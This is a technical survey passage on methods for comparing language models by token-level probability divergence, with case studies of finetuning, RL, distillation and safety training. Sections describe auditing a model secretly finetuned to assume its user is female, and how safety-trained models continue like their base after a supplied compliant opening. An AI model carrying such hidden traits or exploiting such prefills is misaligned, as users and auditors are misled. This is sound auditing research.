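Ranking whole texts can miss a small difference that recurs in thousands of them. If finetuning changes the probability of one common word by 0.05 wherever it appears, no single text will stand out. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) groups individual words instead. It represents each word by numbers that capture both its context and how well each model predicted it, then looks for groups of similar words on which one model does better. The groups it found, such as "were" in phrases like "if you were" and exclamation marks after emotional statements, can be starting points for hypotheses.

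Another option is to rank single positions. Kempf and colleagues did this for two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, dividing the KL divergence at each position by the sum of the two models' entropies:

$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{H_1 + H_2}$$

The division is meant to rank positions where the models clearly disagree above positions where both are uncertain, and its effect is strong. In the soup example, the KL divergence is 0.102 nats and each entropy is 1.14 nats, so the score is 0.045. Suppose instead that one model gives a token probability 0.99 and an alternative 0.01, and the other model reverses these probabilities. The KL divergence is then about 44 times as large as in the soup example, but the score is about 900 times as large.

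Formatting habits are often rigid. At one position Kempf and colleagues found, all 20 continuations from one version opened a formula with two dollar signs, and all 20 from the other opened it with one. Dividing by entropy raises the score of such positions, which is probably part of the reason the strongest disagreements they found were mostly about formatting. A choice between praise and criticism with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would rank far below the choice between one dollar sign and two.

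### Nonsense at the top of the list

The texts with the largest differences may simply be broken. Strobelt and colleagues compared GPT-2 with GPT-2-ArXiv, a version finetuned on scientific papers, on the biomedical texts in BioLang. The top-ranked texts included repetitive strings of nonsense characters, which GPT-2 predicted much better than the finetuned model did.

Such a string could rank first because, after a few repetitions, a model that has picked up the pattern can predict every further character with near certainty, while a model that is worse at copying assigns a lower probability to every token. An ordinary sentence about proteins can't produce such a consistent gap, because even the better model is unsure of many of the words.

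The strings reveal a real difference in how well the two models continue a repeated pattern, but they don't support the conclusion that finetuning on scientific papers made GPT-2 worse at biomedical writing, which the scores alone might suggest. The strings are presumably in the corpus because of some fault in collecting or converting the documents. Strobelt and colleagues present the episode as an unplanned use of LMdiff, for finding errors in datasets.

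Deleting the bad texts from the top 50 may not be enough. If one BioLang text in 100,000 contained such a string, there would be 120 such texts, enough to fill the list more than twice. It's better to filter the whole corpus before ranking it, for example by removing duplicates and any text that a file-compression program shrinks unusually well, which is a sign of repetition. But the filter shouldn't be too strict, because an auditor would want to know if a finetuned model had started to repeat itself.

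### Who wrote the text

The text may come from a person, model A or model B, and its source affects which model appears to predict it better. If model A wrote the text by ordinary sampling, the log ratio favours A on average, however good or bad A is, because that average is the KL divergence, which can't be negative.

Strobelt and colleagues suggest using this advantage to identify which model wrote a text. They show a passage generated by GPT-2 in which GPT-2 gives almost every token a probability at least as high as DistilGPT-2 does. This fits the idea but is weak evidence for it, because GPT-2 predicts most text better anyway. A passage written by DistilGPT-2 would be a better test, because DistilGPT-2 should then give the tokens higher probabilities than GPT-2 does.

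Text written by people doesn't have this built-in bias, so it is suited to comparing how well the models predict an author or a subject. Text written by a model is better for studying behaviour in use because it contains the contexts that the model actually encounters, though it shows only that model's contexts.

*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) has a base model write every response, then scores those responses with the base model and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. Scoring the same responses makes the two trained versions easy to compare with each other. For a version of Qwen3-8B-Base trained on mathematics, the mean JS divergence from the base model was 0.596 at the first token of the response and 0.0314 in the interior, a ratio of 19 to 1. The trained version would evidently often have opened differently, so much of the text it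 scored continued openings it would seldom have chosen, and its own usual openings never appeared.

A *matched design* uses text written by both models. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims and wanted to know whether its predictions had changed mainly where it used to make things up. Both the original and trained models answered factual questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, marked the claims in each answer as supported or unsupported. The researchers then computed the KL divergence between the models at each token, always putting the model that wrote the answer first.

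The base model had to come first in the divergence because it wrote the answers, and the chain rule, as *Sparse but Critical* sets it out, applies only to texts written by the first model. Putting the trained model first would still give a number for each token, but the sum would not estimate the divergence between whole answers in either direction.

The mean divergences per token, in nats, were:

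| Author of the answer, placed first in the KL | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0127 | 0.0166 |
| Trained model | 0.0151 | 0.0187 |

The models differed more on unsupported claims, by 31% in the base model's answers and 24% in the trained model's, so the gap isn't just an effect of which model wrote the answers. According to the paper's main text, the range is 10–20% and the results varied a lot between training runs.

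The columns are harder to interpret. In both, the trained model's answers have the higher divergence, but the text and the direction of the KL changed together, so either could be responsible. Computing the divergence in both directions on both sets of answers would help separate the two effects, and it would take almost no extra compute because both models' distributions are already available at every position.

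### The missed gender assumption

Even a well-designed comparison fails if none of the texts involve the behaviour. Kempf and colleagues examined a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had finetuned to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. The finetuned model and its base each answered 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Kempf and colleagues then compared the answers in two ways. In one, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and software grouped similar differences. In the other, a third model read all the answers, and the researchers identified which of its internal features were active more often for one model's answers than for the other's.

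Neither method found the assumption. Both correctly showed that the finetuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself, but these were only side effects of the training. Prompts such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" did bring out the assumption, so the finetuning had worked.

To find out what had gone wrong, Kempf and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each of the 1,000 prompts was to reveal an assumption about gender. Only 57 scored 4 or more out of 5. They then collected 200 answers from each model to each of these prompts, and had two other models judge whether the answers assumed a female user. The rate was below 7% for both models, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Both judges even found a slightly higher overall rate in the base model.

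With one answer per prompt, a rate of 7% on 57 prompts gives four answers. The original comparison therefore probably contained fewer than four revealing answers among the finetuned model's 1,000, and about as many from the base model. That is too few for any method of comparing the answers to have been much use.

The researchers also tried more prompts from the same source. They had 19,855 WildChat prompts rated, kept 513 with the top score, and again found no significant difference. Prompts that look suitable to a rater may still not elicit the behaviour. For one of the better prompts, which asked for a travel-guide article on staying safe in Morocco, only 30% of the finetuned model's answers assumed the reader was a woman.

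The judging was also unreliable. Two answers about what to pack for Morocco gave nearly identical advice to dress modestly, "especially for women". The same judge decided that one answer assumed a female user and the other didn't.

Comparing token probabilities might have been more sensitive, though nobody seems to have tried it on this pair. Suppose finetuning raises the probability of "woman" after "As a" from 1% to 3%. Twenty sampled answers from each model would probably not reveal the change, but comparing the models' probabilities on a shared text with "As a" in the right place would reveal it directly. Somebody would still have to include such a text. Kempf and colleagues think even their original methods might succeed with prompts written to draw out assumptions about gender.

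### Building texts on which models disagree

Researchers can construct revealing texts instead of hoping that a corpus contains them. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) constructed sentences in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* to find out which of nine language models best matched human judgments. They showed 100 people pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to come across.

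Random pairs of sentences from Reddit did not help tell the models apart. The models nearly always favoured the same sentence and did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices. Even a simple table of how often one word follows another predicted those choices quite well.

Golan and colleagues searched for *controversial pairs* of sentences, in which one model gives a high probability only to the first sentence and another model only to the second. One pair was "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him". GPT-2 rated the Vernon Roche sentence about 100 million times more probable than the rust sentence, while ELECTRA, a model trained to spot replaced words, rated the rust sentence about 370 million times more probable. All ten people who saw the pair chose the rust sentence. Vernon Roche is a character in a series of video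 games, so one hypothesis is that the name appeared often in GPT-2's web training data.

They also wrote new sentences by computer. The search starts from a natural sentence *n* and looks for a sentence *s* that solves

$$\min_s \; \log p(s \mid m_1) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \log p(s \mid m_2) \ge \log p(n \mid m_2)$$

The program tries to make the sentence as unlikely as possible under the first model without making it less likely than the original under the second. At each step it picks one of the eight words and tries replacements from a list of 29,157. It stops after eight failed attempts in a row, then starts again from *n* with the models' roles reversed.

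The sentence "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys" when it was changed to lower GPT-2's probability without lowering ELECTRA's. With the models' roles reversed, it became "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling". The first result suggests that ELECTRA is less sensitive than GPT-2 to whether a sentence makes sense, a hypothesis that could be tested on other sentences.

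These synthetic pairs separated the models even better than the controversial pairs from the corpus, and the weakest models did worse than chance. But nobody would write many of the synthetic sentences, so a difference between models on them may never matter in use. Controversial pairs of natural sentences tend to be hard for people too. At least nine out of ten participants agreed on 52.2% of the random pairs but on only 36.6% of the controversial natural ones.

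Liu and colleagues construct longer texts, generating a separate set with each model. A sampler starts from random tokens and changes them gradually until one model gives the text a fairly high probability, and the other model then scores the result. They leave out texts with the very highest probabilities because these are a few words repeated over and over, much like the strings in BioLang.

In a comparison of the small and medium versions of GPT-2 on 25-token texts, each model gave a higher probability than the other did to about 98% or 99% of the texts it had proposed itself. The medium model usually predicts ordinary text better, but it lost that advantage on the small model's texts. Counting how often each model gives the higher probability to such texts therefore mainly shows which model proposed them.

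The subjects of the texts are more informative. The medium model gave much lower probabilities to some of the small model's texts about databases, and the small model did the same to some of the medium model's texts about media decoders and computer hardware. This is weak evidence for a hypothesis, but Liu and colleagues suggest reading such texts token by token in LMdiff as a next step.

In one exception, Liu and colleagues added a little random noise to the small model's weights, and the original gave almost all texts higher probabilities than the noisy copy did, including texts the copy had proposed. This doesn't contradict the rule that the model that proposes a text has the advantage, because the rule holds only for ordinary sampling and Liu and colleagues reweight their samples. They think the pattern could help detect a model that somebody has copied and slightly altered.

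The more recent *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for inputs that are sensitive to very small changes in the model. These *border inputs* are prompts after which two or more tokens tie for the highest logit. At a low temperature, a tiny change in those logits shifts the tokens' probabilities sharply. If two tokens are tied and an update raises one logit by 0.05, that token's probability goes from 0.5 to only 0.512 at a temperature of 1, but to 0.993 at a temperature of 0.01. A few one-token replies are enough to detect the larger shift, even if the provider returns no log-probabilities.

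Border inputs are excellent for detecting that a model has changed but poor for working out how. Any change can switch which of two nearly equal answers a model gives, including the harmless effects of compression that Dutta and colleagues found on such questions. Inputs on which the models differ by a wide margin are more useful for forming hypotheses.

### A general corpus or a targeted one

A general corpus can reveal differences that nobody thought of, but texts relevant to a particular behaviour may be rare in it. If one text in 1,000 touches on a behaviour, a random sample of 1,000 texts will contain no such text 37% of the time. A sample of 5,000 will almost always contain at least one, but a single text has little effect on an average. Ranking the differences works better than averaging them, provided that the difference on that text is large enough to rank above those caused by formatting,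 synonyms and broken data.

A targeted corpus is more sensitive, but choosing one requires a guess about how the models differ. A hundred questions about clothes, travel and health might well have revealed the gender assumption, but only someone who already suspected it would have chosen them. If the same finetuning had also made the model worse at arithmetic, those questions would not have shown it.

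Sorting a general corpus into topics or situations gives some of the benefits of both. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares two models separately in each of many contexts. For each context, a language model typically reads 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference between them, so a change confined to one context is less likely to be overlooked. *PromptSplit* (2026) instead searches for the categories of prompt that make two generative models give different outputs. In its example, one image generator always draws a woman for the word "person" and another always draws a man. Scores for image quality would not reveal this difference, because neither image is worse.

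For most comparisons, it is better to start with a large general corpus, because scoring existing text takes little compute and doesn't require guessing what to look for. The results can then guide the choice of targeted texts. Varying the general corpus also helps. Kocher and colleagues found that school maths problems revealed a trained belief about writing probabilities as odds. When an auditor already has a specific worry, such as a model treating women and men differently, it makes more sense to write texts that test for it straight away.

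## What comparisons of finetuned models have found

Strobelt and colleagues tried LMdiff on two finetuned versions of GPT-2 in 2021, and both comparisons turned up something they had not expected.

One comparison tested GPT-2 against a version finetuned on papers about natural language processing, using the abstract of one such paper. The finetuned model gave higher probabilities to most of the field's technical terms, such as "attention" and "BLEU" (a score for machine translation). But the original GPT-2 gave higher probabilities to the names of languages and to "Transformer", the type of network that both models use.

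The comparison didn't establish why "Transformer" lost probability. Finetuning may have taught the model to expect "model" or "network" where a paper names its method, which would lower the probability of "Transformer" even if the model had forgotten nothing about it. Comparing the two models' top predictions at that position would show whether this happened. The pattern comes from one abstract and may not hold for other papers, so for now it only suggests a hypothesis.

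In the other comparison, Strobelt and colleagues started with the hypothesis that a German GPT-2 finetuned on Goethe's *Faust* (published in two parts, in 1808 and 1832) would do better than the original model on other old books. They tested both models on snippets from books written between 1200 and 1900, and the original consistently did better. Their printed example comes from *Simplicius Simplicissimus*, a novel of 1668.

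They suggest that the finetuned model may have fitted *Faust*'s style too closely, or that the other books were too different from *Faust*, or too similar to modern German, for the finetuning to help. It may also matter that *Faust* is mostly verse and the novel is prose. The result is a good reason to doubt that training on one old book helps with old books in general, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

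### Shifted and unshifted tokens

Lin and colleagues moved from single passages to statistics over 1,000 answers. As in the AlignTDS demos, they had the base model score the aligned model's answers. They then counted the tokens that the base model ranked first (unshifted), second or third (marginal), and lower (shifted).

For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted, 14.5% marginal and 7.8% shifted. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. In one answer about dogs, the key word "Chihuahua" and the facts about the breed's size were unshifted. The tokens that shifted most often included "However", "cannot", "Here", "To" and "Thank", as well as "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", which tends to introduce a closing reminder.

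Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment mainly teaches a model the style of an assistant, and that the knowledge in its answers comes from the base model. This is a version of the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which Zhou and colleagues proposed earlier in 2023 after finding that 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to finetune a good assistant.

The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they look. In a 200-token answer, they imply about 45 tokens that the base model would not have ranked first, 16 of them shifted, and any of these could be decisive. The base model also predicted each token with the aligned model's preceding words in its context. Lin and colleagues found that a base model answers fluently after "Thank you for asking! The", but without such an opening it may repeat the question or make up new ones. The 77.7% therefore measures how well the base model continues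 an assistant's answer, which is easier than starting one.

The comparison also lacks a baseline for how often unrelated models agree. They would agree on many tokens, because much of any text is easy to predict, such as the later pieces of "Chihuahua" after the first. Having Mistral score the answers from Llama's chat version would show how much agreement to expect from a model with different training.

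Lin and colleagues' other experiment is better evidence. They gave base models a system prompt and three example answers in an assistant's style, without finetuning them. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B then matched or beat their finetuned versions on 1,000 varied instructions. Three fixed examples can't contain the facts needed for 1,000 answers, so the base models must already have had most of them.

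### Is it only style?

Later researchers used the same three classes to study training that had little to do with an assistant's manner. *ADEPT* (2025) applied them to continued pretraining, in which a model learns about a subject by training on more text about it. *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applied them to models trained on reasoning problems made from computer programs. The researchers trained some models by supervised finetuning, which teaches a model to imitate written solutions, and others by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

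| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat training (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Continued pretraining, first subject (*ADEPT*) | 75.6% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| Continued pretraining, mathematics (*ADEPT*) | 85.5% | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| Supervised finetuning on reasoning (Zhang and colleagues) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO on reasoning (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.1% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

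Continued pretraining is meant to teach subject matter, but it shifted about as small a share of tokens as chat training did. So a small share of shifted tokens doesn't show that training changed only style.

The share of tokens that finetuning shifts doesn't measure how much a model has improved either. GRPO shifted about one token in 500, compared with one in 18 for supervised finetuning. But GRPO gave the higher average mathematics score for all three base models that Zhang and colleagues trained. For Qwen3-4B, the averages were 69.0 with GRPO and 65.0 with supervised finetuning.

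There is direct evidence that finetuning changes reasoning as well as style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) finetuned models on increasing numbers of examples and counted formatting mistakes separately from reasoning mistakes. Formatting stopped improving much after about 100 examples, while reasoning continued to improve. At 100 examples, a model's answers could look like those of a model that had learned mathematics and still be wrong. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that many of the changes from chat training are stylistic, but argues that reasoning abilities may not be so superficial.

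A stylistic token can also affect whether an answer is right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes a case where the base model began with a heading marker and the modified model began with "To", as in "To find". This led the modified model to restate what the question asked for and then work step by step. Writing "Therefore" where the base model had "The" also led it to draw a conclusion. Such changes made correct answers more common. "To" is on Lin and colleagues' list of frequently shifted tokens, and although the word can fairly be called stylistic, that label is misleading about its effect.

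*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a related result. A base model, usually Llama-3-70B, drafted most of each answer, and an aligned model supplied a few tokens. Those tokens were enough to give the base model the low entropy typical of aligned models.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticises the hypothesis for lacking a precise definition, which explains part of the disagreement. The paper proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that achieves a given score on a task. With access to a model that had only been pretrained, a program could need megabytes or even gigabytes to achieve a strong score. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough. By this measure, post-training changes more than style, because it makes the model's existing abilities much easier to use.

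Together, the token patterns support the hypothesis that chat training changes how answers open and are organised more often than it changes the facts in them. They are weaker evidence that the training adds no new abilities.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

*Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen team's study, looks much more closely at one kind of finetuning, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several answers to a problem, and software checks which are correct. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones.

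The main comparison is between Qwen2.5-32B and two finetuned versions of it. SimpleRL was trained with GRPO under fairly strict limits on how far the model could change. The other version was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no penalty for moving away from the base model and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model solved about 8% of problems, SimpleRL 26% and DAPO 45%. Each trained model wrote 32 answers to every problem, and the researchers computed the JS divergence from the base model at each position, with 0.1 as the threshold for high divergence.

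DAPO had near-zero divergence at over 83% of positions, and SimpleRL at over 98%. Changes were similarly sparse on AIME 2025, on a set of hard science questions, and in three other models, including one from Mistral.

The top-p cut at 0.7 can hide a difference as well as exaggerate one, so near-zero divergence doesn't always mean that nothing changed. If the base model gives a token 0.71 and the trained model gives it 0.99, both distributions contain only that token after the cut, and the divergence is exactly zero. Without the cut, it would be about 0.09 if a single other token had all the remaining probability. The team checked against the full distributions and found that such cases can't account for most of the agreement.

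The sparsity is a little surprising, because GRPO rewards or penalizes every token in an answer equally. Part of the reason is probably that training pushes a chosen token's logit in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's current probability. A token at 0.5 therefore gets 500 times the push of a token at 0.999. Most tokens in a worked solution are easy to predict, so they get only a small push.

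The entropy results partly fit this explanation. Positions with low divergence mostly had low entropy, and SimpleRL mainly changed predictions where the base model had been uncertain. But DAPO also changed some predictions the base model had been confident about.

To find out why, the researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, varying only the limit on how much a token's probability could rise in a round before training stopped pushing it up. With a limit of 28%, training changed more positions than with a limit of 20%, including more where the base model had been confident, but its largest changes were smaller. So the hypothesis that reinforcement learning changes only uncertain predictions holds fairly well for SimpleRL but fails for DAPO.

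### Where the changes fall and which tokens they favour

Average divergence was highest at the start of an answer, fell through the middle and rose slightly towards the end. *Sparse but Critical* links the early divergence to the choice of approach, and the late divergence to the format of the final answer and the decision to stop. Individual answers, however, had high-divergence positions scattered throughout.

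To compare long and short answers, the researchers divided each token's position by the answer's length. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025), which applies Lin and colleagues' classes to reinforcement learning, does the same and warns that absolute positions can be misleading. For example, token 200 may be halfway through one answer and the last token of another.

Even at high-divergence positions, the two models' leading tokens were mostly the same. For SimpleRL, the base and trained models shared more than 80% of their leading tokens when each model's list had at least two, and the overlap for DAPO was slightly lower. The trained model's most likely token was also the base model's most likely token at about 30% of these positions, and it was in the base model's top three at over 80% of them for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. Most high-divergence positions were therefore unshifted or marginal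 in Lin and colleagues' terms. Only about 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens here had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

This strongly supports the hypothesis that models trained in these ways mostly choose among continuations that were already plausible under the base model. It is weaker evidence that the trained models can do nothing new, because a series of plausible choices can be very unlikely as a whole. If a solution needs ten choices to which the base model gives a probability of 0.2 each, the base model will make all ten about once in ten million attempts, so in practice it would never produce the solution. The researchers also point out that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may matter, since the stronger DAPO models had more of them.

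The changes also became more concentrated as training went on. The researchers scored a finished DAPO model's answers with earlier versions saved during its training. The largest divergences grew fastest, while most positions barely changed.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce sparse changes, though. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with a method that gives extra credit to surprising tokens in correct answers. The method finds these tokens by giving a copy of the model a correct solution and looking for choices that this copy would not have predicted. Ordinary GRPO stayed close to the base model, but the new method produced far more high-divergence positions and raised the probability of more tokens that had been improbable. It also performed better, reaching 27.9% on AIME 2024 when starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 19.8% for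 GRPO.

### The same word in different contexts

In *Sparse but Critical*, the words most often found at DAPO's high-divergence positions included common function words, terms used in reasoning and fragments of equations. Numerals and operators were more typical of low-divergence positions. A list of the words at high-divergence positions is not necessarily a list of what the model learned.

But "the" was among the most frequent high-divergence words, even though its divergence was low in the great majority of places it appeared. Suppose "the" occurs 5,000 times and has high divergence in 2% of them, while "Alternatively" occurs 50 times and has high divergence in 80%. A list sorted by count would rank "the" (100 high-divergence occurrences) above "Alternatively" (40), even though "Alternatively" is the much better clue.

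Dividing each count by the number of times the word occurs would correct for this, but it would still leave out the context. In "the answer is", the word "the" may be a routine choice or may mark the point where the model stops checking its work. A hypothesis about a word should therefore include the context, for example that training made the model more likely to write "the" instead of "Wait" after finding a candidate answer.

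### Supervised finetuning changes more positions

*Sparse but Critical* also compares DAPO with supervised finetuning. The researchers finetuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples from a dataset of answers by DeepSeek-R1, another company's reasoning model. The resulting model had many more high-divergence positions than the DAPO version, and its divergence stayed elevated throughout the answer. It also shared fewer top candidates with the base model and more often chose tokens to which the base model had given low probability.

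For a closer comparison, Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions using either reinforcement learning on the final answers or supervised finetuning on solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. On a set of mathematics problems, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after supervised finetuning. On IFEval, an instruction-following test that has little to do with mathematics, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283.

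When asked to write a resignation email, the model trained by reinforcement learning produced 14 tokens whose rank had changed, such as "formally". The supervised model produced 158, including "Hmm", "Alternatively" and many instances of "Wait". These tokens suggest that the problem was a habit of reasoning aloud, carried over from mathematics into a task that didn't need it. The counts exaggerate the difference between the models, because a model that reasons aloud writes more tokens and so has more that can change.

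Benchmark scores also support the hypothesis that supervised finetuning on mathematics changed how the model handled unrelated requests. On IFEval, the base model scored 69.2, the model trained by reinforcement learning 70.0, and the two supervised versions about 42. The spread of reasoning habits is a likely cause of the lower scores, although one of the supervised versions learned from solutions written without the long reasoning and did just as badly.

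Both studies support the broader hypothesis that supervised finetuning changes more of a model's predictions than reinforcement learning does, at least when the finetuning uses another model's answers. They don't show whether the difference comes from the training method or from the text used for training. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, so training can't directly reward a token that the model never writes, whereas supervised finetuning has to raise the probability of whatever the other model wrote. Finetuning a model on its own correct answers would help separate the two explanations.

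### Finetuning and known facts

Supervised finetuning can also change which facts a model recalls. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama models to answer factual questions without looking anything up. They sorted the training questions into five groups by how often the pretrained model completed the fact correctly, then varied the number of questions.

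The token comparison used only facts that the pretrained Llama-3-8B had learned well, and only the first token of each answer. A plain KL divergence would have been misleading because the pretrained model often predicts a filler word such as "the" before the answer, while the finetuned model answers immediately. The comparison therefore took the finetuned model's ten highest-scoring tokens, rescaled both models' probabilities over them, and computed the KL divergence from the finetuned to the pretrained model.

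Suppose the pretrained model gives "the" a probability of 0.80, "Paris" 0.15 and "Lyon" 0.05, and the finetuned model gives "Paris" 0.75 and "Lyon" 0.25. The plain KL divergence is 1.61 nats. If "the" isn't among the finetuned model's top ten tokens, the rescaled divergence is zero, because both models give "Paris" three times the probability of "Lyon". The rescaling removes the change in format and keeps any change in which answer is more likely. Lin and colleagues' classes don't separate these two kinds of change, and would count "Paris" as marginal.

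The divergence fell as the number of training questions rose from 60 to 240, then rose as more were added. Ye and colleagues attribute the high starting value to unstable training on very little data. The later rise was steepest for models trained on facts that the pretrained model had rarely or never completed correctly, and those models also got worse at recalling facts that it had completed reliably. On the latter facts, Llama-3-8B scored 83.5% after training on 1,920 questions about facts that the pretrained model had never completed correctly, and 93.2% after training on the same number of questions about facts it had completed reliably.

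These results support the hypothesis that finetuning on unfamiliar facts damages recall of familiar ones. The rescaled divergence is also a useful warning sign, but its correlation with the errors doesn't show that the change at the first token caused them, because a broader change in the model could have caused both.

### What safety training leaves in place

Lin and colleagues' lists contain only tokens that the aligned model wrote, so they can't show which tokens training made less likely. Diff Mining can, because it compares tokens across the whole vocabulary. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) also uses a measure that can identify tokens that training made less likely. These *base-favoured tokens* have a higher probability under the base model than under the safety-trained model.

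One comparison of a safety-trained model with its base model covered roughly the first 20 positions of answers to ordinary instructions and to harmful requests. The answers to harmful requests started from a supplied opening that had already begun to comply. For these answers, the KL divergence from the safety-trained model to the base model fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5. The number of base-favoured tokens fell from about 45 to 35, compared with a fall from 30 to 25 for ordinary instructions. Most of the common base-favoured tokens were line breaks, brackets, quotation marks and other formatting, and hardly any were harmful words.

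Bach and colleagues conclude that safety training changed the early positions most and left the base model's preferences partly in place at later ones. The divergence supports this better than the token counts do. Because probabilities add up to 1, any change in the distribution lowers at least one token's probability, which makes that token base-favoured. A token that training pushed from 0.30 to 0.001 would count as base-favoured, even though training had almost eliminated it.

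The choice of models weakens the finding about formatting. The base model was Llama-3.1-8B, but the safety-trained one was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta made from the earlier Llama 3. Some of the results may therefore come from differences between the two base models. Comparing each finetuned model with its own base would remove this doubt.

Lin et al. and the Qwen team also found that differences shrink after the opening. Shared text could explain part of this, since each further word gives both models more context. It can't explain all of it, because the Qwen team's supervised model, measured the same way, remained clearly different from its base throughout the answer. The evidence therefore supports the hypothesis that safety training changes the opening of an answer most. It only suggests that a safety-trained model will continue like its base model once it has begun to comply, because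 a model with a divergence of 0.5 at every token could still stop and refuse.

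## What comparisons of distilled, smaller and larger models have found

Three of LMdiff's case studies from 2021 compared GPT-2 with its distilled version, DistilGPT-2. In one, Strobelt and colleagues compared how the two models ranked the correct answers to CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-2 commonly ranked them one to five places higher. In one extreme case, GPT-2 ranked the answer 3rd and DistilGPT-2 ranked it 466th.

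This suggests that distillation can erase particular facts while leaving most others nearly intact. Strobelt and colleagues asked whether the forgotten facts have something in common. One answer can't settle that, because even two equally good models would differ widely on a few of the 12,102 questions, and DistilGPT-2 may have done much better than GPT-2 on some of the others. It may also have assigned a high probability to a different wording of the same answer. If it did lose the fact, the cause could be its size rather than the distillation. Checking that would require a third model, as small as DistilGPT-2 but trained on ordinary text without a teacher.

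In another case, the researchers took a WinoBias sentence and added a phrase saying which profession the pronoun referred to. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 ranked "him" and "her" in opposite orders, and only GPT-2 completed the added phrase correctly, with "Tailor". The hypothesis is that distillation can reverse the order of a model's preferences, which would matter if it made the model more biased. But if GPT-2 gave the two pronouns probabilities of, for example, 0.21 and 0.20, a shift of about one percentage point could swap them. A claim about bias would require counting the swaps in each direction over all 3,160 sentences.

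In the remaining case, a passage written by GPT-2, GPT-2 assigned nearly every token at least as high a probability as DistilGPT-2 did. This suggests that a reader can use token probabilities to tell which of two models wrote a text. With ordinary sampling, the model that wrote the text gives its tokens a higher log probability on average, and the difference adds up, so a long enough text should be enough to identify the model. This passage alone can't confirm that, because GPT-2 usually predicts text better than DistilGPT-2, whoever wrote it.

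It isn't certain that either model generated this passage. LMdiff's collection of generated texts came from a GPT-2 with 762 million parameters, sampling only from its 40 most probable tokens. DistilGPT-2 imitates the smallest GPT-2. If the passage came from that collection and the comparison used the smallest GPT-2, then a third model generated it, and the colours show only that the smallest GPT-2 predicts the larger GPT-2's text better than DistilGPT-2 does.

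### What a student should copy

Distillation can use more than the teacher's finished texts. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, give the standard training objective, which in simplified form is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\big[-\ln p_S(x)\big] + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's next-token distributions, and $x$ is the token that actually comes next. The first term is the ordinary loss for training on text. The second penalises differences between the student's distribution and the teacher's, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

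If a text continues "The soup was" with "hot", the student learns from only that one word. From the teacher's distribution, it also learns that "good" was nearly as likely and "salty" much less so. In theory, a perfect student would match that distribution in every context.

A much smaller student can't do that, so the direction of the KL divergence affects which errors it makes. Suppose the teacher gives "hot" and "good" 0.49 each and "blue" 0.02, and the student can only spread its probability evenly over the three words or give "hot" 0.96 and the other two 0.02 each. KL from teacher to student is lower for the even spread (0.32 nats against 1.24), because the other option gives "good" far too little probability. KL from student to teacher is lower for the concentrated option (0.58 nats against 0.68), because the even spread gives "blue" far too much.

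The teacher's certainty also affects the student. *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (2025) describes a trade-off in which a more selective teacher produces a student that writes more reliably but covers less of the original distribution. Many models marketed as distilled learn from a teacher's texts, which show only one token per position, rather than from its probabilities.

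### Facts and passages that students lose

*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) includes the control that LMdiff's case lacked. The researchers trained a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million passages of web text, then trained two models with 1.4 billion parameters on the same passages, one by distillation from the teacher and one without distillation. They counted a passage as memorized if a model, given 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

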